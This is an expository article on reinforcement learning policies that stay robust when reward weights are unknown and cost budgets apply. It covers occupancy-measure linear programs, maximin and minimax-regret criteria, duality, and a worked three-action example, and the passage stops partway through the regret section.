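# Policies robust to unknown reward weights in constrained reinforcement learning

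## Policies, reward weights and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program controlling a machine or a simulated body, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers commonly define the reward as a weighted sum of several measures, such as speed, energy use and comfort. They may also impose constraints, such as a cap on expected cost that the agent must stay within even when exceeding it would earn more reward. When nobody knows the right weights at training time, designers can look for behaviour that does well across a range of weights. This research draws on robust optimisation, multi-objective planning and the theory of constrained decision processes.

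Someone can know every feature in a reward and still not know what weights to give them. Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a program lands a small craft between two flags, has a reward that is a weighted sum of eight features. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the description and pseudocode of all eight, plus 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing. The participants had only to choose the weights. Five of them could see the total reward their weights gave each clip; the other six also saw a score for how well those totals agreed with the expert. The five adjusted their weights 50 times on average, and agents trained with the resulting weights landed on the pad in 20% of trials. The six averaged 44 adjustments, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of trials. The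 standard error on the 20% is 20 percentage points, which is what one success and four failures among five people would produce, so the study gives only a rough estimate of the score's benefit. Still, most people in the group without the score ended with weights that did not work, even though all of them had advanced degrees and a complete list of features.

Reward designers usually work by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. In a separate study, the same team asked 30 experts to write a reward for a small grid world where the agent must drink before it can eat, and 53% wrote one whose best policy differed from what they wanted. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) uses a reward with five weights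 (1, 0.5, 20, 0.01 and 0.01), which its designers also found by trial and error.

Reward weights are hard to choose partly because a weight does not translate directly into an outcome. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out that doubling the weight on power output need not double the power a plant produces. They also object that an engineer who guesses the weights for a water reservoir is deciding a trade-off between flooding, irrigation and electricity that a government should decide. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) add that people find it very hard to put exact numbers on the strength of their preferences, and tend to confuse the quality of a state itself with the quality of the states it leads to.

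*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) separates choosing objectives from weighting them. For a driving task, it identifies four objectives (short time, low cost, few collisions, little passenger discomfort), defines a measure for each, such as trip duration in seconds, and only then fits weights. Methods for robustness to unknown weights start from such a list of measures, and varying the weights cannot add a measure that the list omits.

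### Policies and returns

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of sequential choice. It has finite sets of states and actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, and rewards. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state, and it is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state. Here the reward is a vector $r(s,a)$ with one entry per measure.

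Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from the start by $\gamma^t$. The return vector of a policy collects its expected discounted totals, one per measure:

$$J(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ is a convenience that makes the coefficients $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so $J$ is a weighted average reward per step, on the same scale as the rewards.

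Reward weights $w$ turn this vector into one number, the dot product $w \cdot J(\pi)$. Only the direction of $w$ matters, as Shi and Knox note, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Researchers therefore often use non-negative weights that sum to 1. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) calls such linear preferences ubiquitous in the field but acknowledges their limits. A weighted sum cannot express every preference. For example, Hayes and colleagues mention that it may not express a preference for fair outcomes among several participants.

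The weight set $W$ contains all weightings that the designer regards as possible. The designer might specify only that safety counts at least twice as much as speed, which is a linear inequality. An answer to a question like "which of these two trips was better?" also gives a linear inequality, because it places $w$ on one side of a plane. A bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities is a convex polytope, a flat-sided body with finitely many corners. Regan and Boutilier describe what is known about an uncertain reward in the same form, whether the knowledge comes from prior bounds, questions or observed behavior.

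### Occupancy measures

Return is an awkward function of a policy's action probabilities. Changing an action in one state changes how often the agent reaches other states, and so changes the effect of everything it does there. The remedy is to describe a policy by how often it does each thing. Its occupancy measure is

$$\mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

the discounted frequency with which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. These frequencies sum to 1. Swapping the order of the sums in the definition of return gives, for each measure $i$,

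$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a).$$

This is linear in $\mu$: the rewards are fixed coefficients, and all the dynamics sit inside the frequencies.

Not every table of frequencies is possible, since an agent cannot be somewhere without having started there or arrived there. The flow equations express this, one for each state $s$:

$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\rho(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a').$$

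The left side is the total frequency of $s$, and the right side adds the share that comes from starting in $s$ to the share that flows in from any state, including $s$ itself, one step earlier.

To get the policy back, divide action frequency by state frequency:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')}.$$

In a state with frequency zero, the policy can choose any action. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short proof that the recovered policy has the original frequencies. Substituting the ratio into the flow equations gives a linear system for the state frequencies alone, with transitions governed by the recovered policy. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution. The original state frequencies and those of the recovered policy both solve it, so they are equal. Every non-negative solution of the flow equations is therefore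 the occupancy measure of some policy. A policy that uses the whole past also has frequencies that satisfy the equations, so some memoryless policy has the same frequencies.

A two-state process from the same post illustrates the arithmetic. In the left state the agent can stay or go right; in the right state it can only stay. The agent starts on the left, and $\gamma = 1/2$. An agent that always stays has frequency 1 on "stay left" and 0 elsewhere. An agent that goes right at once has frequency 1/2 on "go right" and 1/2 on "stay right". Averaging the two tables with equal weight gives 1/2 on "stay left", 1/4 on "go right" and 1/4 on "stay right". The left state has total frequency 3/4, so the recovered policy stays there with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3.

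That recovered policy is a mixture, a policy that reproduces a weighted average of several policies' occupancy measures. Because return is linear in the occupancy measure, the mixture's return vector is the same weighted average of their return vectors. The mixture stays in the left state with probability 2/3 rather than 1/2 because an agent that stays keeps returning to that state, while an agent that leaves visits it only once. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, give the general correction for long-run averages when two deterministic policies differ in a single state, which is to weight each policy's share by how often it visits that state. The same correction gives 2/3 here. A designer could instead toss one fair coin at the start and follow the chosen policy throughout. The expected totals would be the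 same, but each run would follow only one of the two policies.

### Why the corners are deterministic policies

The set of all occupancy measures is a polytope because the frequencies sum to 1 and satisfy finitely many linear conditions, namely the flow equations and non-negativity. Its corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this.

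The corners of the polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. A corner is a point that is not the average of two different points of the polytope. A deterministic policy's occupancy measure is zero on every action the policy does not choose. If it were the average of two other occupancy measures, both would also be zero on those actions, because frequencies cannot be negative. Their policies would then choose the same action as the deterministic policy in every state they visit, so all three measures would be the same. The deterministic policy's occupancy measure is therefore a corner. Conversely, for every corner there is a linear function that reaches its maximum over the polytope only at that corner. An MDP with this function as its reward has a deterministic optimal policy, as does every MDP with a single reward. Because the maximiser is unique, the corner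 must be that policy's occupancy measure.

The match between deterministic policies and corners is not quite one to one, because policies that differ only in states they never reach have identical frequencies and so share a corner (*Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, 2025).

The return vectors also form a polytope, because each is a linear image of an occupancy measure and a linear image of a polytope is a polytope. This return polytope has one dimension per entry of the return vector instead of one per state-action pair. Luo and Pappas show, again for long-run averages, that every corner of the return polytope comes from a corner of the occupancy polytope. However, a corner of the occupancy polytope can map to the interior of the return polytope, so a deterministic policy's return vector may not be a corner.

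### Budgets and the linear program

A constrained MDP adds one or more costs $c_k(s,a)$, each with a budget $b_k$ for its expected discounted total. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure for the same reason that return is. Each budget is then one more linear inequality, and for known weights $w$ the whole problem is a linear program, the maximisation of a linear function under linear conditions:

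$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\; w\cdot r(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \text{the flow equations},\quad \mu(s,a)\ge 0,\\ & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c_k(s,a)\le b_k \quad\text{for each cost } k.\end{aligned}$$

A budget on the plain discounted total must be multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to match the normalised frequencies. The program is small compared with the set of policies it searches. With 20 states, 4 actions in each and one budget, it has 80 unknowns, 20 equations and one inequality for the budget, while there are $4^{20}$ deterministic policies, about a trillion.

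Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe constraints as having strict priority, so a policy that breaks one ranks below every policy that keeps them all, whatever its rewards. A cost budget is a constraint of this kind. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reject replacing the budget with a negative weight on cost, because whether the resulting policy is safe would then depend on the weights, which are uncertain.

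A Lagrange multiplier replaces a budget on cost with a penalty, which subtracts the multiplier times the cost from the reward. With the right multiplier, an optimal policy of the constrained problem is also optimal for the penalised reward, and the multiplier is the rate at which the best return would rise with a slightly larger budget.

Budget constraints remove parts of the occupancy polytope, but what remains is still a polytope as long as some policy meets them all. Li and colleagues prove the corresponding result for return vectors in fixed-length tasks. Their result depends on allowing randomised policies, and the constraints can create corners that no deterministic policy reaches.

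### A three-action example

A small problem with one state and three actions illustrates all of this. Action $a_1$ gives the reward pair (3, 0) per step, $a_2$ gives (0, 3) and $a_3$ gives (1, 1). Each use of $a_1$ has a cost of 1, and the other actions have no cost. The average cost must be at most 0.4, with all totals normalised per step. The reward weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

With one state, the flow equations require only that the frequencies sum to 1, so the occupancy measure is the list of action probabilities $(p_1,p_2,p_3)$ and does not depend on the discount factor. The return vector is $(3p_1+p_3,\ 3p_2+p_3)$, and the budget constraint is $p_1\le 0.4$.

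Without the budget, the possible return vectors $(J_1, J_2)$ fill a triangle with corners (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), one for each action. In terms of return, the budget is $2J_1+J_2\le 4.2$. It cuts off the corner at (3, 0) and leaves a four-sided region with corners (0, 3), (1.2, 1.8), (1.8, 0.6) and (1, 1).

| Corner | Probability of $a_1$ | Probability of $a_2$ | Probability of $a_3$ | Average cost |
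|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1.2, 1.8) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (1.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Each feasible return vector $(J_1, J_2)$ comes from exactly one set of action probabilities: $p_1=(2J_1+J_2-3)/3$, $p_2=(J_1+2J_2-3)/3$ and $p_3=3-J_1-J_2$. For instance, the return vector $(1, 2)$ comes from playing $a_1$ with probability $1/3$ and $a_2$ with probability $2/3$.

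Suppose the weights turn out to be (0.8, 0.2). The actions are then worth 2.4, 0.6 and 1.0 per step. The linear program uses $a_1$ as much as the budget allows and fills the remaining steps with $a_3$, which gives the corner (1.8, 0.6) and a weighted return of 1.56. Each extra unit of probability on $a_1$ replaces $a_3$ and adds 1.4 to the return, so the Lagrange multiplier is 1.4. Raising the budget from 0.4 to 0.41 would lift the return to 1.574.

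### Three tasks that look alike

Methods of planning for unknown reward weights differ in what the planner must have ready when the weights become known, if they ever do. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes stored sets of policies, exploration without a reward and minimax regret from a variant in which the planner reserves a few first actions in advance and plans the rest once the weights are known. In its example of a freight terminal with four departure bays, reserving two well-chosen bays loses nothing under any weighting.

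Sometimes the planner must commit to a single policy before anyone knows the weights. Regan and Boutilier study this case, with rewards known only to lie in a polytope. In the three-action example, the planner picks one point of the four-sided region. At (1.2, 1.8), the agent earns 1.2 if only the first measure matters and 1.8 if only the second does. To compare such points, the planner needs a criterion, such as the return under the least favourable weighting or the regret, which is the shortfall from the best feasible return for each weighting.

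If the weights will be known before the agent acts, the planner can compute a set of policies in advance and choose from it later. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that must trade travel time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily and computing a new plan every day is too slow. The planner instead computes a coverage set once, which contains an optimal policy for every price, and each morning selects the policy for that day's price. A coverage set does not replace a single robust policy, because a planner who never learns the price must still decide which policy to run, and the best hedge may be a mixture that is not in the set.

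The planner may also not know the MDP. It then has to collect data that it can use later to compute a policy for whatever weights are specified, so exploration produces a dataset rather than a policy. Li and colleagues explore once with no preference specified, and afterwards compute a policy for any preference without interacting with the environment again. Their preferences enter through a nonlinear formula, so the task carries over to weighted sums more directly than their algorithm does. Constraints apply earlier here than in the other two tasks, because the learner must satisfy them while collecting data. In the three-action example, the learner has to try $a_1$ to find out what reward it gives, while keeping average cost within 0.4. Li and colleagues start from a policy that is known to stay strictly within the budgets and whose costs are also known. In the example, the learner could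 start by always playing $a_2$, then gradually play $a_1$ more often.

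## Maximising the worst-case return

A planner who must commit to one policy before learning the weights can judge each candidate by the weighting that suits it least. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, trace this worst-case rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, who advocated it in 1945. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, state it for MDPs with uncertain rewards. A maximin policy solves

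$$\max_{\pi\ \text{within budget}}\ \min_{w\in W}\ w\cdot J(\pi).$$

The costs do not depend on $w$, so an unfavourable weighting can lower a policy's return but cannot push it over a budget.

### The linear program

For a fixed policy, $w\cdot J(\pi)$ is linear in $w$, and a linear function on a polytope has its minimum at a corner. The planner therefore only needs to check the corners $w^1,\dots,w^m$ of the weight set. A slack variable $t$ stands for the smallest of the $m$ returns:

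$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & t\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\; w^j\cdot r(s,a)\ \ge\ t \quad\text{for each corner } j,\\ & \text{the flow equations},\quad \mu(s,a)\ge 0,\\ & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c_k(s,a)\le b_k\quad\text{for each cost } k.\end{aligned}$$

The program pushes $t$ up until it meets the lowest return, and the policy follows from the frequencies as before.

A weight set can have far more corners than inequalities. If each of 20 weights lies in its own interval, 40 inequalities describe the set, but it has $2^{20}$ corners, about a million. Regan and Boutilier point to constraint generation as a way to avoid listing them all. The planner solves the program with a few corners, finds the weighting that is worst for the resulting policy, adds it and solves again. It stops when no weighting gives the current policy a return below $t$. Grand-Clément (2026),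 in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes using linear-programming duality instead to replace the inner minimum with a maximum, which leaves one linear program whose size depends on the number of inequalities.

Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve an MDP state by state, does not work here. With a single known reward, some policy is best from every starting state, but Grand-Clément shows that a maximin policy can depend on the start. In his example, only the first step counts, and an unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1 sets the rewards. In the first state, the better action gives $1-t$. In the second, the agent can choose a safe action that gives 0 or a risky one that gives $2t-1$. An agent that always starts in the second state should choose the safe action, because the risky one could give $-1$. If both starts are equally likely, the agent should choose the risky action half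 the time, because its reward rises with $t$ while the first state's reward falls. This guarantees an average reward of 1/4, while always choosing the safe action guarantees only 0.

### When every weighting is possible

Suppose the designer knows only that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Then $w\cdot J$ is a weighted average of the entries of $J$, which cannot be lower than the smallest entry and equals it when all the weight sits there. The worst weighting puts everything on the worst objective, and the criterion becomes

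$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_i\ J_i(\pi).$$

Maximising the worst-case return gives max-min fairness between objectives, which is why Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) adopt it in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their examples, a network operator has promised all users the same data rate and so wants to raise the rate of the worst-served user.

The fairness applies to expected returns, so individual runs can still be unequal. In the three-action example without its budget, an agent could toss a coin once and then play $a_1$ forever or $a_2$ forever. Its expected return vector is (1.5, 1.5), but in every run one objective has a return of zero.

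With the budget in place, the maximin policy lies at (1.4, 1.4), where the line $J_1=J_2$ meets the budget edge $2J_1+J_2=4.2$. The formulas for the action probabilities give 0.4 each for $a_1$ and $a_2$ and 0.2 for $a_3$. This policy earns 1.4 under every weighting. It is a mixture of two of the feasible region's four corners, with weight two thirds on (1.2, 1.8) and one third on (1.8, 0.6).

### Searching for the worst weighting

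Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first. Here the dual has a multiplier for each corner of the weight set, a price $y_k\ge 0$ for each cost and a number $v(s)$ for each flow equation. The variable $t$ appears in the objective with coefficient 1, which forces the corner multipliers to sum to 1. They therefore average the corners into a single weighting $w$ in $W$, and every weighting in $W$ arises in this way. What remains is

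$$\begin{aligned}\min_{w\in W,\ v,\ y\ge 0}\quad & (1-\gamma)\sum_s \rho(s)\,v(s)+\sum_k b_k\,y_k\\ \text{subject to}\quad & v(s)\ \ge\ w\cdot r(s,a)-\sum_k y_k\,c_k(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for all } s,a.\end{aligned}$$

At the optimum, $v(s)$ is the best discounted total an agent can achieve from state $s$ when it is penalised $y_k$ for each unit of cost $k$. With $w$ fixed, the program is the dual of the ordinary constrained problem at those weights, so its optimum is the best feasible return, $V(w)$. The full program also optimises over $w$, so it finds the weights that minimise $V(w)$.

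The function $V$ is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, one for each corner of the feasible return polytope, so it is convex and piecewise linear. Park and colleagues prove this for problems without budgets, where the number of pieces is at most the number of deterministic policies. Because $V$ is convex, a search that moves downhill in $w$ cannot get stuck at a weighting that is only locally worst.

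In the example, let $w_1$ be the weight on the first measure. The best attainable return is

- $3-3w_1$ for $w_1$ up to 1/2, from the corner (0, 3);
- $1.8-0.6w_1$ between 1/2 and 2/3, from the corner (1.2, 1.8);
- $0.6+1.2w_1$ above 2/3, from the corner (1.8, 0.6).

As the weights vary, the best return within the budget falls from 3 to 1.4 and then rises to 1.8, so the worst weighting is (2/3, 1/3). At those weights the three actions are worth 2, 1 and 1 per step. A Lagrange multiplier of 1 on the cost reduces the value of $a_1$ to 1 as well, giving the tie needed for an optimal policy to use all three actions. The dual objective is $1+0.4\times 1=1.4$, the same value as before. Raising the budget from 0.4 to 0.41 therefore raises the guaranteed return to 1.41.

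### What advance knowledge of the weights is worth

A linear program and its dual have the same optimal value, so

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{w\in W} w\cdot J(\pi)\;=\;\min_{w\in W}\max_{\pi} w\cdot J(\pi).$$

On the left side, the agent commits to a policy and then faces the worst weights for it. On the right side, the agent learns the weights first and chooses the best policy for them. The right side is at least as large as the left, because an agent that knows the weights can ignore them. The two sides are equal by John von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Here, the second player chooses the weights. Grand-Clément proves the equality for any closed, bounded and convex set of rewards, whether or not it has flat sides.

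In the example, even an agent told the weights in advance can earn at most 1.4 if the weights are (2/3, 1/3). The equality concerns only the worst case. If the weights are (0, 1), the informed agent earns 3, while the maximin policy still earns 1.4.

The theorem requires the weight set to be convex. Suppose the only possible weightings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best single policy still guarantees 1.4, because its worst case was already at one of these two weightings. The informed agent now earns either 1.8 or 3, because the weighting (2/3, 1/3), where it earned less, is no longer possible.

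The equality also requires mixing. Without the budget, the only deterministic policies in the example are to play $a_1$, $a_2$ or $a_3$ forever, and the best of these is $a_3$, which guarantees 1. An agent that also cannot mix but is told the weights first earns the largest of $3w_1$, $3w_2$ and 1, which is always at least 1.5. The equality therefore fails, since the left side is 1 and the right side is 1.5. Allowing mixtures raises the left side to 1.5, so the equality holds again. With the budget, $a_1$ alone is infeasible and both sides equal 1 even without mixing, so ruling out mixing does not always create a gap.

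The third premise is that return is linear in the weights and in the occupancy measure. This does not hold when the transition probabilities are uncertain, because changing them changes the occupancy measure. Grand-Clément notes that maximising the worst-case return is then NP-hard in general, even with only two candidate transition models, so no efficient method is known for all cases.

All of this still holds under budgets, because they leave the set of occupancy measures convex. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that constrained reinforcement learning is itself a worst-case problem in which the opponent chooses the Lagrange multipliers on the costs, provided that some policy stays strictly within every budget. In the dual above, the opponent chooses both the reward weights and these multipliers.

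An agent can infer the weights from the rewards it observes, but whether this improves its worst-case return again depends on convexity. Grand-Clément considers two actions, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with 0, where the agent isn't told which is which. A fixed policy can guarantee a normalised return of only 1/2. An agent that sees its rewards can try one action at random and then keep to the better one, which gives $(1+\gamma)/2$, or 0.95 when $\gamma=0.9$. If all the weightings in between are also possible, this advantage disappears, because both actions might give exactly 1/2, leaving nothing useful to learn.

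### Why the worst weighting does not give the policy

Solving for the worst weighting and then running ordinary reinforcement learning with those weights can produce a policy with a poor worst-case return. Park and colleagues show this using the three actions without a budget. The first step correctly finds that the worst weighting is (1/2, 1/2) and the value is 1.5. At those weights, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are each worth 1.5 and $a_3$ is worth 1. A greedy deterministic policy picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and plays it forever, so its return vector is (3, 0) or (0, 3) and its worst-case return is zero.

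At the worst weighting, every mixture of $a_1$ and $a_2$ is optimal, including the maximin policy. Only the requirement $J_1=J_2$ picks out the even mixture, and a planner who keeps only the weights loses that requirement. The same problem occurs with the budget. At weights (2/3, 1/3), every point on the edge between (1.2, 1.8) and (1.8, 0.6) earns a weighted return of 1.4, but a solver that returns the second corner guarantees only 0.6.

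A planner who knows the transition probabilities and rewards can avoid the problem by solving the first linear program, which contains the policy explicitly. Park and colleagues want a method that learns without such a model, so they change the objective. They add $\alpha$ times the entropy of the action probabilities, $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The best value in each state then satisfies

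$$v(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\alpha\big[w\cdot r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\big]\Big),$$

a smooth version of the usual maximum over actions. Each weighting now has exactly one optimal policy, which chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value divided by $\alpha$. At the worst weighting for the new objective, that policy also solves the new maximin problem.

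In their example, $a_1$ and $a_2$ each get probability $1/(2+e^{-1/(2\alpha)})$. With $\alpha=0.5$, this probability is 0.42 and the worst-case return is 1.42. With $\alpha=0.1$, the probability is 0.498 and the worst-case return is 1.498, so the distortion decreases as $\alpha$ gets smaller.

The weights and the budget's Lagrange multiplier must be solved for again when the entropy term is included. The weights stay at (1/2, 1/2) in the symmetric case, but they change in the budgeted example. There, the old weights (2/3, 1/3) and the old multiplier of 1 leave all three actions tied, so the exponential rule plays each a third of the time, for a guarantee of 1.33. Solving again with $\alpha=0.1$ moves the weights to about (0.644, 0.356) and the multiplier to 0.86, and the rule then gives the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

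The first linear program can have several solutions, some worse than others. Suppose the designer learns that the second measure matters at least as much as the first, so that $w_1$ is at most 1/2. Every mixture of the corners (0, 3) and (1.2, 1.8) now guarantees 1.5. But always playing $a_2$, which gives (0, 3), earns more than any other mixture at every weighting except (1/2, 1/2), where they tie. Grand-Clément proves that no other policy beats a maximin policy on every criterion, but one can beat it on some and tie on the rest. The criteria here are the returns at the corners of the weight set. The planner can rule this out with a second program that keeps the guarantee fixed and maximises the sum of these returns.

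### Conservatism, units and width

Regan and Boutilier object that maximin policies are conservative, and prefer to minimise regret. In the example, the maximin policy gives up little return if the weights are (1/2, 1/2), where the best possible return is 1.5, but more than half if they are (0, 1), where the best is 3. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which plans for the worst of several reward functions consistent with a designer's stated one, acknowledges a similar drawback in its own method. The robot avoids lava that the designer forgot to mention, but it would also avoid a pot of gold.

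How cautious the agent is depends on where the minimum is taken. *Inverse Reward Design* also tries a version in which the worst weights can change at every step. In the three-action example, the worst weights then make $a_1$ and $a_2$ worth 0 and $a_3$ worth 1, so the agent always plays $a_3$ and gives up the 1.4 for a guarantee of 1. The stepwise version still worked better in that paper's experiments, probably because the planner had only a sample of weightings and none of them was bad for every kind of terrain.

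A planner with a best guess $w^0$ can soften the criterion by blending the return at that guess with the worst-case return. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) traces such blends to work by Xu and Mannor in 2006 and by Delage and Mannor in 2010. For linear rewards, a blend is maximin in disguise. Giving the guess a share $\theta$ of the objective yields

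$$\theta\, w^0\cdot J+(1-\theta)\min_{w\in W}w\cdot J=\min_{w\in W}\big(\theta w^0+(1-\theta)w\big)\cdot J,$$

which is the worst-case return over a copy of $W$ shrunk towards $w^0$. With the guess (0.2, 0.8) and equal shares, the planner in the example moves to the corner (1.2, 1.8). The return at the guess rises from 1.4 to 1.68, and the guarantee over all weightings falls from 1.4 to 1.2.

A more basic objection is that the maximin policy depends on the units and zero point of each measure. Adding a constant to a measure doesn't change which policy is best for one known weighting, but it can change the maximin policy, because maximin compares returns across weightings. If the designer adds 1 to the first measure at every step, the maximin policy in the example plays $a_1$ a third of the time and $a_2$ the rest, and never uses $a_3$. Doubling the first measure, as a change of units might,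 happens to lead to the same policy.

The choice of units is easier to handle than the choice of zero point. If a change of units doubles the first measure, the designer can halve its weight, which leaves every product $w\cdot J$ and the policy unchanged. Problems arise when the designer allows "all weights that sum to 1" without asking what a unit of each measure is worth. The zero point has to be set against a baseline. *Inverse Reward Design* tests three: the starting state, the average features seen in training, and a measure of how much reward is available overall. The training average worked best, though according to the paper the right choice probably depends on the situation. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) compares an agent's feature totals with those of an expert it is learning to match, so any constant cancels. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026),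 in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, require every candidate reward to have the same mean and the same spread under a reference policy, and show that the particular values chosen do not affect the best policy. Using regret also removes the effect of the zero point, because adding a constant raises the policy's return and the best return equally.

The guarantee finally depends on which weightings the designer admits. In the example the effect is uneven:

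| Possible values of $w_1$ | Worst $w_1$ | Guaranteed return | Return vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2/3 | 1.4 | (1.4, 1.4) |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 2/3 | 1.4 | (1.4, 1.4) |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.7 | 1.44 | (1.8, 0.6) |

Cutting the range to a tenth of its width changes neither the policy nor the guarantee as long as 2/3 stays inside it. Excluding 2/3 changes the policy but raises the guarantee by only 0.04. If the designer's narrower range is wrong and the true weights are (0, 1), the new policy earns 0.6, while the cautious one would have earned 1.4.

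Some methods make the width of the reward set an explicit setting. Liu, Sun and Zheng admit every reward that has a chosen correlation with a stated one, measured on the reference policy's behaviour. Lowering the correlation gives more protection but keeps the agent less close to the stated reward. The correlation doesn't constrain rewards in situations the reference policy never reaches, where the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad, so the agent has to stay in situations that policy does reach.

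Kurtz and van Parys doubt that designers can always choose the set's width well. When an estimate comes from a machine-learning model without reliable error bounds, a set wide enough to be safe may be so wide that its guarantee is worthless. They propose choosing a decision by limiting, at every width, how far its worst-case cost exceeds the lowest achievable at that width.

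## Minimising the worst-case regret

If the weights in the three-action example turn out to be (0, 1), the maximin policy earns 1.4, while a planner who knew the weights beforehand would have earned 3. Regret is this shortfall. For a policy $\pi$ and weights $w$ it is

$$R(\pi,w)=V(w)-w\cdot J(\pi),$$

where $V(w)$ is, as before, the best return that any policy within the budgets can get at those weights. A minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret over the weight set as small as possible:

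$$\min_{\pi\ \text{within budget}}\ \max_{w\in W}\ R(\pi,w).$$

The criterion comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Regan and Boutilier applied it to MDPs with uncertain rewards in 2009, and remark that Savage suggested it without endorsing it. *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) studied the same gap under the name "parametric regret". *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) points out that elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "regret" usually means the total reward that a learner loses during training. Here the policy is fixed in advance and does not learn.

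In their 2010 paper, Regan and Boutilier also define regret between two policies. The pairwise maximum regret of $\pi$ against a competitor $\pi'$ is

$$\mathrm{PMR}(\pi,\pi')=\max_{w\in W}\ w\cdot\big(J(\pi')-J(\pi)\big),$$

the most that a planner could lose by running $\pi$ instead of $\pi'$. The largest pairwise regret over all feasible competitors equals the maximum regret of $\pi$, because it makes no difference whether one maximises over the weights or over the competitors first. An imagined opponent therefore picks both the weights and the policy that embarrasses $\pi$ most at those weights.

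A policy's worst-case return can be low just because every policy does badly at certain weights. As Regan and Boutilier put it, a policy has regret at given weights only if some other policy does better at those weights. If a policy's maximum regret is $\delta$, no feasible policy can beat it by more than $\delta$ in expected return, whatever the weights are.

This difference removes a defect of the maximin program, which cannot choose between several tied policies when the designer knows that $w_1$ is at most 1/2. Always playing $a_2$ is optimal at every remaining weighting, so its maximum regret is zero. Every other policy in the example has positive regret at (0, 1). Whenever some policy is optimal at every weighting in the set, minimising the maximum regret finds such a policy.

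### Why only the corners matter

For a fixed policy, regret is convex in the weights. The function $V$ is convex, and subtracting the linear function $w\cdot J(\pi)$ leaves it convex. Now take any weighting in $W$ and write it as an average of the corners, $w=\sum_j\lambda_j w^j$, with non-negative $\lambda_j$ that sum to 1. Convexity gives

$$R(\pi,w)\ \le\ \sum_j\lambda_j R(\pi,w^j)\ \le\ \max_j R(\pi,w^j).$$

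No weighting inside the set can produce more regret than the worst corner. The planner can therefore compute the best feasible return $V(w^j)$ at each corner, which takes one ordinary constrained linear program per corner, and then solve

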